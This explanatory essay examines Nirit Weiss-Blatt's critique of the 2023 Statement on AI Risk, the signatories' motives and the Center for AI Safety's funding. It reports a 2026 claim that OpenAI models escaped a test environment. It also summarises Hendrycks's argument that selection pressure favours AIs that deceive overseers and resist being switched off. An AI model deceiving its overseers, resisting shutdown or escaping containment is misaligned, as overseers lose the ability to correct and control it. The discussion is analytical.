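# Nirit Weiss-Blatt on the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

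## What was the May 2023 statement, and who is Nirit Weiss-Blatt?

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence warning that artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023, signed by several hundred researchers, executives and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how journalists cover technology companies, counts it among the main events of the "AI panic", her term for the wave of extinction warnings, press coverage and restrictive policy proposals that began that year. She was still writing about the people behind the statement in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), her review of a documentary in which CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, appears.

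### The sentence and its signatories

The statement is 22 words long. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", along with other "societal-scale risks", and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. This is a claim about priorities, with no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill anybody. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one percent or ninety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was less careful in its publicity. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk that the signatories had not put their names to.

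More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the New York Times article that launched it. Thirty-eight of them were from Google DeepMind, according to *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (The Spokesman-Review, 2023). CAIS confirmed each name by email or personal contact.

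The academic signatures carried the most scientific weight. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) for their work on neural networks, signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by reward. More than a hundred AI professors signed the statement.

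Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of their companies, signed the statement. So did executives from Microsoft and Google and well-known engineers such as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. No leader of Meta signed, including Yann LeCun, who ran its AI research and had won the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

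CAIS had also sought people who knew the other dangers the statement mentions. It found professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, as well as philosophers, legal scholars and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. A week later, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. By 2024 the list included Bill Gates, the philosopher Peter Singer and the musician Grimes. It also included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two donors who are important in Weiss-Blatt's account.

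### Why CAIS published it

Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang in 2022. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale" risks from AI, which it pursues through research, advocacy and what it calls field-building, which means helping more people work on the subject. For example, it runs a computing cluster for safety researchers and has paid for a fellowship for philosophers.

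The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gave two purposes for the short text. It would make it easier for people worried about the most severe risks to speak up, which they found hard, and it would create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the worry. In game theory and philosophy, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries in private and thinks hardly any colleagues do has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of names removes that reason. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the first purpose on the day of release, so it was not added later.

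Hendrycks gave Roose much the same explanation. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". The way the statement circulated fits his explanation. CAIS first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed it.

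The lack of remedies was deliberate too. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter, to draw a broader consensus. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long menu "dilutes the message". A week later, Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. As a result, nobody can tell from a signature what the signatory fears or wants done.

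The CAIS statement contained no specific requests, which helped it win support from laboratory heads that the "pause letter" of March 2023 had lacked. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), another AI nonprofit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few people from the leading laboratories did. Two months later, the heads of three of those laboratories signed the CAIS statement. They did not oppose regulation in general. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that same month that the government should intervene, and he favored licenses for the makers of the largest models.

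Besides extinction, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter named misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as problems, and it endorsed several proposals from researchers who work on AI's present harms. The extinction warning spread more widely, though. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Critics answered within hours. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "the AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract the public from data theft, energy use and biased systems.

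### Existential risk, effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of some equally irreversible catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control over their future. The term is a little wider than the statement, which mentions only extinction. The usual worry about AI is that developers will build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but fail to give it exactly the aims they intended. Even without malice, the system may then pursue its aims at human expense, and people may be unable to stop it. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who expects that a superintelligence that wiped out humanity would have done so because it "turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Skeptics in 2023 mainly disputed the first part of this argument,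 that developers will build such a capable system. They thought the technology was too immature for such fears, and wanted attention to go to biased and false answers from existing systems.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Weiss-Blatt dates the organized movement to February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its best-known early cause was providing mosquito nets against malaria in Africa, which was cheap and measurable.

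The argument for moving from mosquito nets to AI rests on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count. On this reasoning, even a small risk of extinction can outweigh a large and certain problem. The obvious weakness is the probability estimate. Researchers can measure in trials how many deaths a mosquito net prevents, but they have no comparable way to measure how much a research grant lowers the risk from machines that do not yet exist. Many effective altruists still accept the argument and give priority to AI, while others have stayed with global health or animal welfare.

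A second movement, the rationalists, overlaps with the first so much that even insiders have trouble separating them. It grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and expects advanced AI to kill everyone. The rationalists set out to improve human reasoning, and many of them concluded that AI was the most important thing to reason about. In her Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt traces much of the extinction debate to these two communities.

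Much of the movement's money has come through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a priority in 2016, alongside its work on global health, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. By Weiss-Blatt's reckoning, it has been CAIS's main donor, so Moskovitz both signed the statement and helped fund the organization that published it.

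### A student of technology coverage

According to her CV in *about me*, Weiss-Blatt worked in public relations from 2005 to 2009, for clients in fields such as telecommunications and consumer electronics. From 2010 to 2017 she covered Israel's technology industry, first as a journalist and then as a deputy editor. During those years she also wrote her doctoral dissertation on technology bloggers' role in the flow of information.

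It drew on two classic theories of communication. Agenda-setting research starts from the observation that the press has more influence over which subjects people think about than over what they conclude. In the "two-step flow" model, news reaches much of the public through opinion leaders, who pass it on with their own emphasis. Together, the theories suggest that the interesting person is often an intermediary, such as a blogger or much-quoted expert, who influences what other people discuss.

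Weiss-Blatt then held a research fellowship at the University of Southern California, which led to her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* (2021). In it, she set out to explain why American journalists turned on Silicon Valley in 2017 after years of flattering it. She ran 253,462 news articles and blog posts through a media-monitoring tool to find when coverage of the big tech companies peaked. She then analyzed 130 of the companies' press releases, posts and statements, and interviewed 13 technology journalists and five public-relations professionals.

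Her central image is a pendulum. Reporters had glorified the founders, and this provoked excessive blame later. She found that the companies answered very different scandals with much the same phrases. The book also says plenty about how stories get made. In it, a former reporter recalls that a journalist could lose access to executives after writing a negative article.

In her writing on AI, she likewise asks who framed a story, who repeated it and who gains from the repetition. In March 2023 she published a reader's guide to ten standard "frames" for AI news, taken from a 2022 study by three other media researchers. They range from "Gate to Heaven", where machines bring utopia, to "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", where they threaten human existence. On repetition, she notes in Freethink that a writer at The Guardian reported five times as many readers for an article on AI's worst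 cases as for its companion on the best ones. In April 2023 she argued that Altman's frightening remarks about AI also advertised OpenAI's products.

All of this predates the statement. On 10 May, twenty days before CAIS released it, Weiss-Blatt (2023) presented a list of seven failings in AI coverage on her blog. By then she had also defined "AI doomer", her critical label for people who publicly predict that AI will wipe out humanity. So she already had a theory of a panic, and the statement became a new case for it. This matters when reading her, because a researcher who already has a theory will find it easy to fit the next event into it.

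She has since condensed her method into three questions for reporters: who is warning, what frameworks shaped the warning, and who pays for the work? These are good questions, and a journalist who skips them will miss part of the story. But the answers don't establish whether a warning is true, since a well-funded person with a motive may still be right. The questions also apply to Weiss-Blatt, who began her career in corporate publicity and wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* with analysts from the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, two organizations that favor light regulation of technology. She and her colleagues do grant in that paper that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue soberly.

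The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes Weiss-Blatt as an independent researcher who has documented how some outlets favor talk of extinction over present harms. But it also cites several studies suggesting that AI coverage as a whole follows the industry's lead and that critical voices are far from dominant. If so, the panic she describes is a conspicuous part of the coverage, but only one part.

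Weiss-Blatt has contributed to Techdirt, a technology news site, since April 2021 and has written her own newsletter, "AI Panic", since September 2023. Her main discussions of the statement are two year-end reviews on Techdirt, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* (22 December 2023) and its sequel, *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* (30 December 2024). The paper with Thierer and Barkley, from May 2024, covers some of the same material and quotes Hendrycks at length. In the Freethink article, which she describes as a small part of a forthcoming book, she suggests questions reporters might ask Hendrycks. Several issues of the newsletter discuss the donors.

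## How does she read the statement and its signatories?

Weiss-Blatt writes little about the statement itself. Her review of the year, Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, gives it three sentences. She writes that the letter "claimed AI is as risky as pandemics and nuclear war". She names CAIS as the initiator, Hendrycks and Zhang as the founders of CAIS, and Open Philanthropy as the source of over 90% of CAIS's funds. Then she gives the headline under which the New York Times launched the letter. To show the success of the open letters, she quotes Robert Wiblin, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who declared that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate", and FLI's Max Tegmark, who celebrated that the threat was "going mainstream".

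She doesn't discuss anyone as a signatory. A reader learns from the headline that "industry leaders" were warning of extinction, but not that Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred professors had signed. Because she directs her usual questions at the organizers, she leaves out the people whose names made the statement news.

### "As risky as pandemics and nuclear war"

The signatories endorsed a claim about priorities, not about the size of the risk, so her paraphrase doesn't quite match what they signed. Someone could think nuclear war is ten times more likely than an AI catastrophe and still want AI to be a priority because so few people work on it.

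Still, the phrase "societal-scale risks" does put AI in one class with pandemics and nuclear war, and journalists made the same comparison as Weiss-Blatt on the first day. The New York Times described a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars", and the trade site CIO Dive wrote that the signatories were "equating the risks". The Center for AI Safety had invited this reading with its own headline. Weiss-Blatt repeated the press version, which is a little awkward for a critic of "pack journalism". Her version is also milder than the original in one way, since it omits extinction, and many people who reject talk of extinction could accept that AI is as risky as a pandemic.

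She next writes that "these statements" flooded the opinion pages with doomsday theories, and quotes four writers as examples. But according to the dates in her 2024 paper with colleagues, three of the four published before the CAIS statement of 30 May: Yudkowsky in March, the magazine editor Michael Cuenco in April and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on 9 May. Only Hendrycks's essay in Time came later, a day after the statement. The CAIS statement therefore cannot have encouraged the other three, though the pause letter may have.

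The same paper contains her most direct discussion of the signatories. She and her co-authors quote the statement in full and name Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, among those who signed. They write that some AI pioneers "escalated their rhetoric" after the letters. But two of their three quotations from Hinton date from 3 and 4 May 2023, and both quotations from Mostaque also predate the statement. Both men had therefore already expressed their fears publicly when CAIS collected their signatures.

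Her comments on the signatories from that time are harder to find. Weiss-Blatt published nothing on Techdirt between 26 April and 22 December 2023, and her newsletter did not start until September. The 2024 paper cites a few of her Twitter posts. On 1 June she quoted Kevin Roose, the New York Times reporter, who found the warnings "highly unusual" after more than a decade of covering technology. On 3 June she asked why doomers initiate open letters, answered "Because they draw all the attention", and called the practice a "PR stunt". She was commenting there on the organizers and gave no reason why anybody signed.

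### Fear as marketing and fear as a livelihood

Weiss-Blatt described two motives for frightening people about AI in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which she published in Techdirt on 14 April 2023, more than six weeks before the statement.

She calls one of them "AI Panic Marketing", with Altman as the example. He had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in human history. To explain why a chief executive would talk this way about his own product, she draws on Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, who argued that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. She compares this to the earlier panic over social media, when critics who said that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything were repeating its pitch to advertisers without meaning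 to. Talk of a machine that could replace humanity, she argues, similarly appeals to investors and future employees.

The other motive is "Panic-as-a-Business". Her examples are Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who is known for his warnings about social media in the film *The Social Dilemma*. She judges them more harshly than Altman, who at least has a real product to sell. The others, she writes, sell panic, and it is "their main career, and their source of income".

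The marketing explanation has some force, but her own evidence weakens it. She quotes Altman saying in 2016 that his friends liked to discuss how the world would end, that an attack by AI was one of the popular scenarios, and that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. This was six years before ChatGPT, so he had no chatbot to advertise, though he did have researchers to recruit and money to raise. The remark doesn't refute her, but it suggests that he had the fear, or at least the habit of talking about it, well before he had customers.

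Marketing could explain why Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Mostaque signed the statement, and perhaps why employees who hold shares did. It does not explain why other AI companies stayed away. If fear sells AI, Meta had a reason to sign too, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The livelihood motive could explain signatures from people at nonprofits funded by donations for AI safety, such as Yudkowsky. Fast Company Middle East names him among the signatories in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* Neither motive does much to explain why a professor of epidemiology or a former president of Estonia signed.

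The marketing explanation is hardest to apply to Hinton and Bengio. Hinton had just left Google, so any marketing would have been for a former employer, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Both had made their careers by developing neural networks, and warning that the result may kill everyone does not make that work look good. Both kept raising the subject after the headlines had passed. Bengio issued another extinction warning in May 2026, and in September Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was a "not unreasonable" estimate.

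Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors quote both men at length but don't attribute a motive to either. The closest they come is quoting Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, about a "savior complex" in people who "want to save us from the inevitable doom that only they see". Vanity might motivate a famous scientist who doesn't need money. But a critic could make the same charge against anyone who warns of anything, and it is hard to imagine how Hinton could disprove it.

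Most of the signatories are not doomers by her own definition. In the *Playbook* she lists six criteria, adds a seventh from Adam Thierer, and insists that a doomer must meet all of them. Among other things, he must claim that only he and a chosen few can stop the AI, and that frightened people should therefore fund his work. A professor who signs one sentence and asks for nothing makes no such claims. She writes that Harris and Yudkowsky meet all seven criteria.

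### A signatory who did not believe it

Besides having something to sell or believing the warning, a signatory might want to support a different concern. Weiss-Blatt makes this point about the pause letter, many of whose signatories, she writes, "did not actually believe AI poses an existential risk". She has good grounds, since two researchers had interviewed early signatories and found most of them more concerned with present problems. She does not say the same of the CAIS statement, and it probably applies less there, because a signatory could agree with parts of the pause letter, which ran to several paragraphs, and ignore the rest, while the statement is a single sentence about the risk of extinction.

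It still fits at least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier. On 1 June 2023, two days after the release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed the statement but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had read the statement that way. He had reasoned that the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and resolved not to sign group statements again.

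Schneier read the statement much as Weiss-Blatt paraphrases it, as a comparison between AI and two other dangers, and found nothing extreme in it. His example would have helped her case, but she leaves him out of her review. CAIS wanted the list to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it included Schneier even though he did not hold that belief.

Schneier cites three researchers on how many other signatories were like him. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan thought most believed runaway AI was still some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Their guess concerns timing, and a person who thinks extinction will only be possible in forty years can still sign in good faith.

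### The charge that companies wanted to steer regulation

Critics often combine Weiss-Blatt's two motives with a separate accusation, that the companies signed to keep regulators away from their existing products or to get rules that suited them. Critics made this accusation as soon as the statement appeared. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype" that distracts regulators from concrete harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!", while companies increased their control of the industry. He also granted that most of the signatories meant well.

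Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, gives a fuller version for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives talk about a much larger future harm that makes discrimination and deepfakes look small. His main evidence is a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by American AI companies. He writes that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI.

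This sequence of events is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril does not show that the statement caused the later ones. He also writes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, when they signed it and CAIS published it. The difference matters if one is accusing the companies of a strategy. Altman's conduct is better evidence. He had been calling for regulation, yet when the EU proposed rules he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, as DW reported, before partly taking this back. Someone who wants regulation in general but objects to the rules being proposed may well be trying to choose his own.

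Weiss-Blatt shares some of this. She and her co-authors quote Bender's complaint about distraction with approval, and AlgorithmWatch credited her as the inspiration for a chart of panic-makers it published in July 2023. But she and Kayser-Bril complain of opposite effects on policy. He thinks the warnings weakened the AI Act, while she writes that Tegmark successfully pushed the EU to include general-purpose AI systems in the Act, and that fear of extinction leads governments to regulate too much. Both could be right about different parts of the law. The desire to influence regulation is a motive for companies, but it explains why the academics signed no better than marketing does.

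### Do the insiders mean it?

Outsiders have more evidence now than in 2023, when they had little besides public remarks. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, writes Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Those who signed included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. A later report, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, puts the number at roughly 1,400.

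The letter shows that worry about the pace of development is common inside the companies. It is weaker evidence that employees worry about extinction, since they asked for a way to slow down and did not have to name the danger they feared. They also gave up little by signing.

Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there about four months and had previously worked at OpenAI. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and said he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's value. Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees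 were generally more concerned.

Many people took this as marketing too. Anthropic planned to list on the stock market within weeks, at a value that could reach $2 trillion, and according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger's post was widely seen as either a blunder or a calculated use of fear. The post was odd as marketing, though, because it also said Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, and David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded that the listing wait for an investigation. Tenbarge (2026) nevertheless describes a billionaire campaign to profit from panic in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*.

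So it has become hard to argue that insiders are only pretending to be afraid. Even Marcus (2026), a firm skeptic, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon helped reveal what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, though he rejects the prediction itself. But employees who are not worried have less reason to post, and Marks was giving an impression, not survey results. These accounts are also weak evidence of why three chief executives signed in 2023. Altman could have believed every word of the statement and still noticed that it was good for business. The evidence doesn't rule out the weaker marketing explanation, that frightening talk helps sell AI whether or not the speaker means it.

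Hubinger and Marks could still have a livelihood motive as well, because they are paid to work on AI safety and that work matters more if the danger is real. This motive fits Coxon poorly, since Coxon gave up the salary along with the equity.

The insiders could still be wrong. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable on the subject, and that most of their predictions have failed. This is a better objection than insincerity because it also applies to people who mean what they say. On capabilities, however, the past year has favored the insiders. Axios reports great leaps in autonomy, in hacking and in AI's ability to speed up AI research. These advances don't settle whether such systems would escape control and kill people, and neither do the 150 million views of Coxon's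 post. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Weiss-Blatt holds the attention that open letters draw against them, but a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so that attention is not evidence that the signatories are wrong.

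## What does she say about Dan Hendrycks and the money behind CAIS?

Weiss-Blatt's main claim about CAIS's money, made in her 2023 review on Techdirt, is that Open Philanthropy supplied "over 90%" of it. She also writes there that Hendrycks advises an AI company while warning that humanity may lose its place on Earth. In the sequel, she adds his estimate of the odds of doom, his views on evolution and his role in a California bill.

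### Checking the 90 percent

Weiss-Blatt does not say how she arrived at the 90 percent figure. VentureBeat had printed it five months earlier, in a July 2023 article about Hendrycks's new role at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also without showing a calculation. She evidently knew the article, since she quotes a sentence from it one paragraph before giving the figure, so the two reports are probably not independent.

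The grants are public. Open Philanthropy recommends them, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, pays them. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists all four amounts. Good Ventures entries such as *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* and *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* give the months of the grants.

| Award date | Purpose | Amount | Running total |
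|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop, competition prizes | $1,433,000 | $6,593,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 | $10,618,729 |
| October 2023 | "Exit grant" | $1,866,559 | $12,485,288 |

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* reports that CAIS took in $6,660,060 in 2022, its first year. The profile is built from Form 990s, the annual returns that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities. Dividing $5,160,000 by CAIS's total income gives 77 percent.

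Even that may be too high, because CAIS had another large donor in 2022. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September, before FTX went bankrupt. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that FTX's new managers later sought an accounting of the money, which CAIS refused to provide voluntarily.

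The FTX money and the November award add up to $11.66 million, which is $5 million more than CAIS reported as income for 2022. The simplest explanation is that CAIS recorded the November award in 2023, and Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another compilation of tax filings, lists it under that year. In that case, FTX supplied nearly all of CAIS's income in 2022 and Open Philanthropy supplied little or none. Alternatively, CAIS may not have counted the FTX money as income, or another body may have received it on CAIS's behalf. The 77 percent figure would then be correct, but "over 90%" is wrong for 2022 in either case.

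It is much closer for 2023. Grantable records $10.7 million in grants for that year, of which Good Ventures gave 86 percent. Adding the February and October awards, which that list omits, raises the share to 89 percent. Most of the rest came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages giving accounts for other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Cause IQ also lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, without giving a year. If that money was also given in 2023, the share falls to 84 percent.

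Weiss-Blatt's claim was roughly right for the year CAIS published the statement, but wrong if she meant everything CAIS had received since its founding, because Open Philanthropy's share is at most two thirds once the FTX money is counted. Leaving out the FTX money weakens her own case. Bankman-Fried was another major donor in effective altruism, and her review names FTX's Future Fund among the funders of the wider field. News of the $6.5 million had come out two months before she published, so she could have written that CAIS had relied on two donors from the same movement, one of whom had just been convicted of fraud.

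Open Philanthropy was also already ending its support. It described the October 2023 award as an "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations, and did not give a reason. CAIS nevertheless took in $10,235,085 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Revenue*. Grantable finds only $2.3 million of grants for that year and none from Good Ventures. It is unclear who gave most of the other $7.9 million, because American charities need not publish the names of individual donors. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. That is only about 3 percent of the year's income, but a reporter following Weiss-Blatt's method should ask about it, since OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement. CAIS later hired a chief operating officer, Josué Estrada, partly to raise money from institutions and "individuals in tech and beyond".

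### What the money can explain

Three of the four awards, worth $10.6 million, came before 30 May 2023. CAIS had five employees in 2022 and spent $816,760, so the awards mattered a great deal to it. Open Philanthropy was interested in existential risk, and an organization that gets most of its income from one funder has a reason to keep that funder interested.

A donor also chooses whom to fund. Open Philanthropy could look for researchers who already shared its fears and give them staff and computers, so it did not need to persuade Hendrycks of anything. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated had to find money elsewhere. Weiss-Blatt's point is most useful in helping to explain why a well-staffed nonprofit existed in 2023 to collect signatures for a one-sentence statement about extinction.

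But the grants have no bearing on whether the statement is true, and they don't show that anyone was paid to sign it. Some of the general support presumably paid for the open letter, but the other purposes listed on the grant pages are a fellowship, a workshop and prizes. Donors and signatories have closer financial ties outside CAIS. VentureBeat notes that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Much of Anthropic's early funding came from wealthy people close to effective altruism, including the signatories Moskovitz and Tallinn. Unlike a grant to CAIS, those investments could have given them a commercial interest in how the public saw AI.

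### Evolution and the 80 percent

Weiss-Blatt's best-known quotation from Hendrycks, that we may be on "a pathway toward being supplanted as the earth's dominant species", comes from the essay he published in Time the day after the statement. In her 2023 review, he warns that we "could be" on this pathway, but the sequel, Techdirt's *2024*, changes this to "are", which turns a possibility into a forecast.

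The sequel also quotes him as saying that "evolutionary pressure will likely ingrain AIs with behaviors that promote self-preservation". Hendrycks set out his reasoning in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which she does not examine.

The paper relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. A population evolves, with or without genes, if its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. AI systems vary because many developers build many versions. New ones resemble old ones because developers reuse the data, code and methods that worked. Companies copy the systems that make money and drop the rest.

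Hendrycks then argues that under these conditions, competition can push people to hand control to AI even if nobody wants to, because a company that lets its AI act without waiting for human approval will be faster than a cautious rival. A system that misleads its overseers when this helps it, or that is hard to switch off, is more likely to stay in use and be copied, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. To counter this pressure, he suggests carefully designing AI systems' motives, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

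A serious objection is that people do the selecting here. Breeders have made dogs tamer than wolves, and customers have good reason to get rid of an AI that lies to them. But this assumes that people can see the trait they are selecting for, and a company that rewards its systems for seeming honest will keep skilled liars as well as honest systems. It also assumes that people are free to choose, and Hendrycks argues that competition leaves them less and less choice. I think his argument gives a reason to worry, but it doesn't show how to estimate the likelihood of the bad outcome.

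It therefore can't support the "80% probability of doom" that Weiss-Blatt attributes to him in the same passage. Her endnote for this figure cites a tweet by Hendrycks and an article in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument is a fair reply to the 80% figure, but less of a reply to the statement, which contains no number.

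### A "CERN for AI" and a dollar a year

Hendrycks also proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. Weiss-Blatt quotes, without giving a date, a passage in which a multinational laboratory would "soak up the bulk" of the world's AI chips and so sideline the big commercial labs. She presents this as another extreme idea. The proposal is drastic, but it fits poorly with the suspicion that CAIS was serving the companies' interests, since it would have taken computing power away from the companies whose heads had signed the statement.

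She is more sarcastic about his hope that American regulation might lead to shared standards that China "might" also accept, writing "because, of course, China will slow down as well". He had hedged his remark, and she gives no argument against it.

The xAI role is more awkward for him because he was directing a nonprofit that warns of extinction while advising a company that wanted to build the technology. Musk hired him as an adviser in July 2023, about six weeks after the Time essay, and VentureBeat writes that Musk had played a key role in getting AI leaders to sign the statement. Weiss-Blatt mentions the xAI role in a single parenthesis and leaves the reader to infer hypocrisy.

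She leaves out what xAI pays Hendrycks. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's profile on a Singapore government site, he advises xAI independently for a symbolic salary of $1 and holds no equity. He has little to gain financially from the role, though he may still gain influence or standing, and his name may make xAI look more careful than it is.

Hendrycks also had a larger holding, equity in an AI company. When opponents of the California bill called it a conflict of interest, he gave away about $20 million of it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the AI safety movement. The blog called the opponents "trolls", and one reader objected that they may have been pointing out a real conflict. The reader had a point, since anyone who lobbies for AI rules while owning part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, whatever his motives, until he gives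 up the shares.

Hendrycks earns his living from CAIS, so Weiss-Blatt's livelihood motive applies to him to some extent. CAIS paid him $119,465 in 2022, and Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts the executive director's pay for 2024 at $321,000. But the equity he gave up was worth about 60 years of that salary.

Hendrycks told The Boston Globe that he had never been an adherent of effective altruism, though he had "brushed up against the movement", and that AI safety can and does stand apart from it. VentureBeat, which reported his comments, added that he took Open Philanthropy's money and had said he became interested in AI safety through 80,000 Hours, a career program with ties to the movement. Someone can find a cause through a movement, and take its money, without joining it. But these facts put him closer to the movement than his reply suggests, and Weiss-Blatt could reasonably have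 printed both the reply and the facts.

### The California bill

After these quotations, Weiss-Blatt writes that "next thing you know," Hendrycks was working with the California state senator Scott Wiener to pass an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. CAIS's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was a sponsor, which in California means an outside group that helps to write and promote a bill. The fund was small, with an income of $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.

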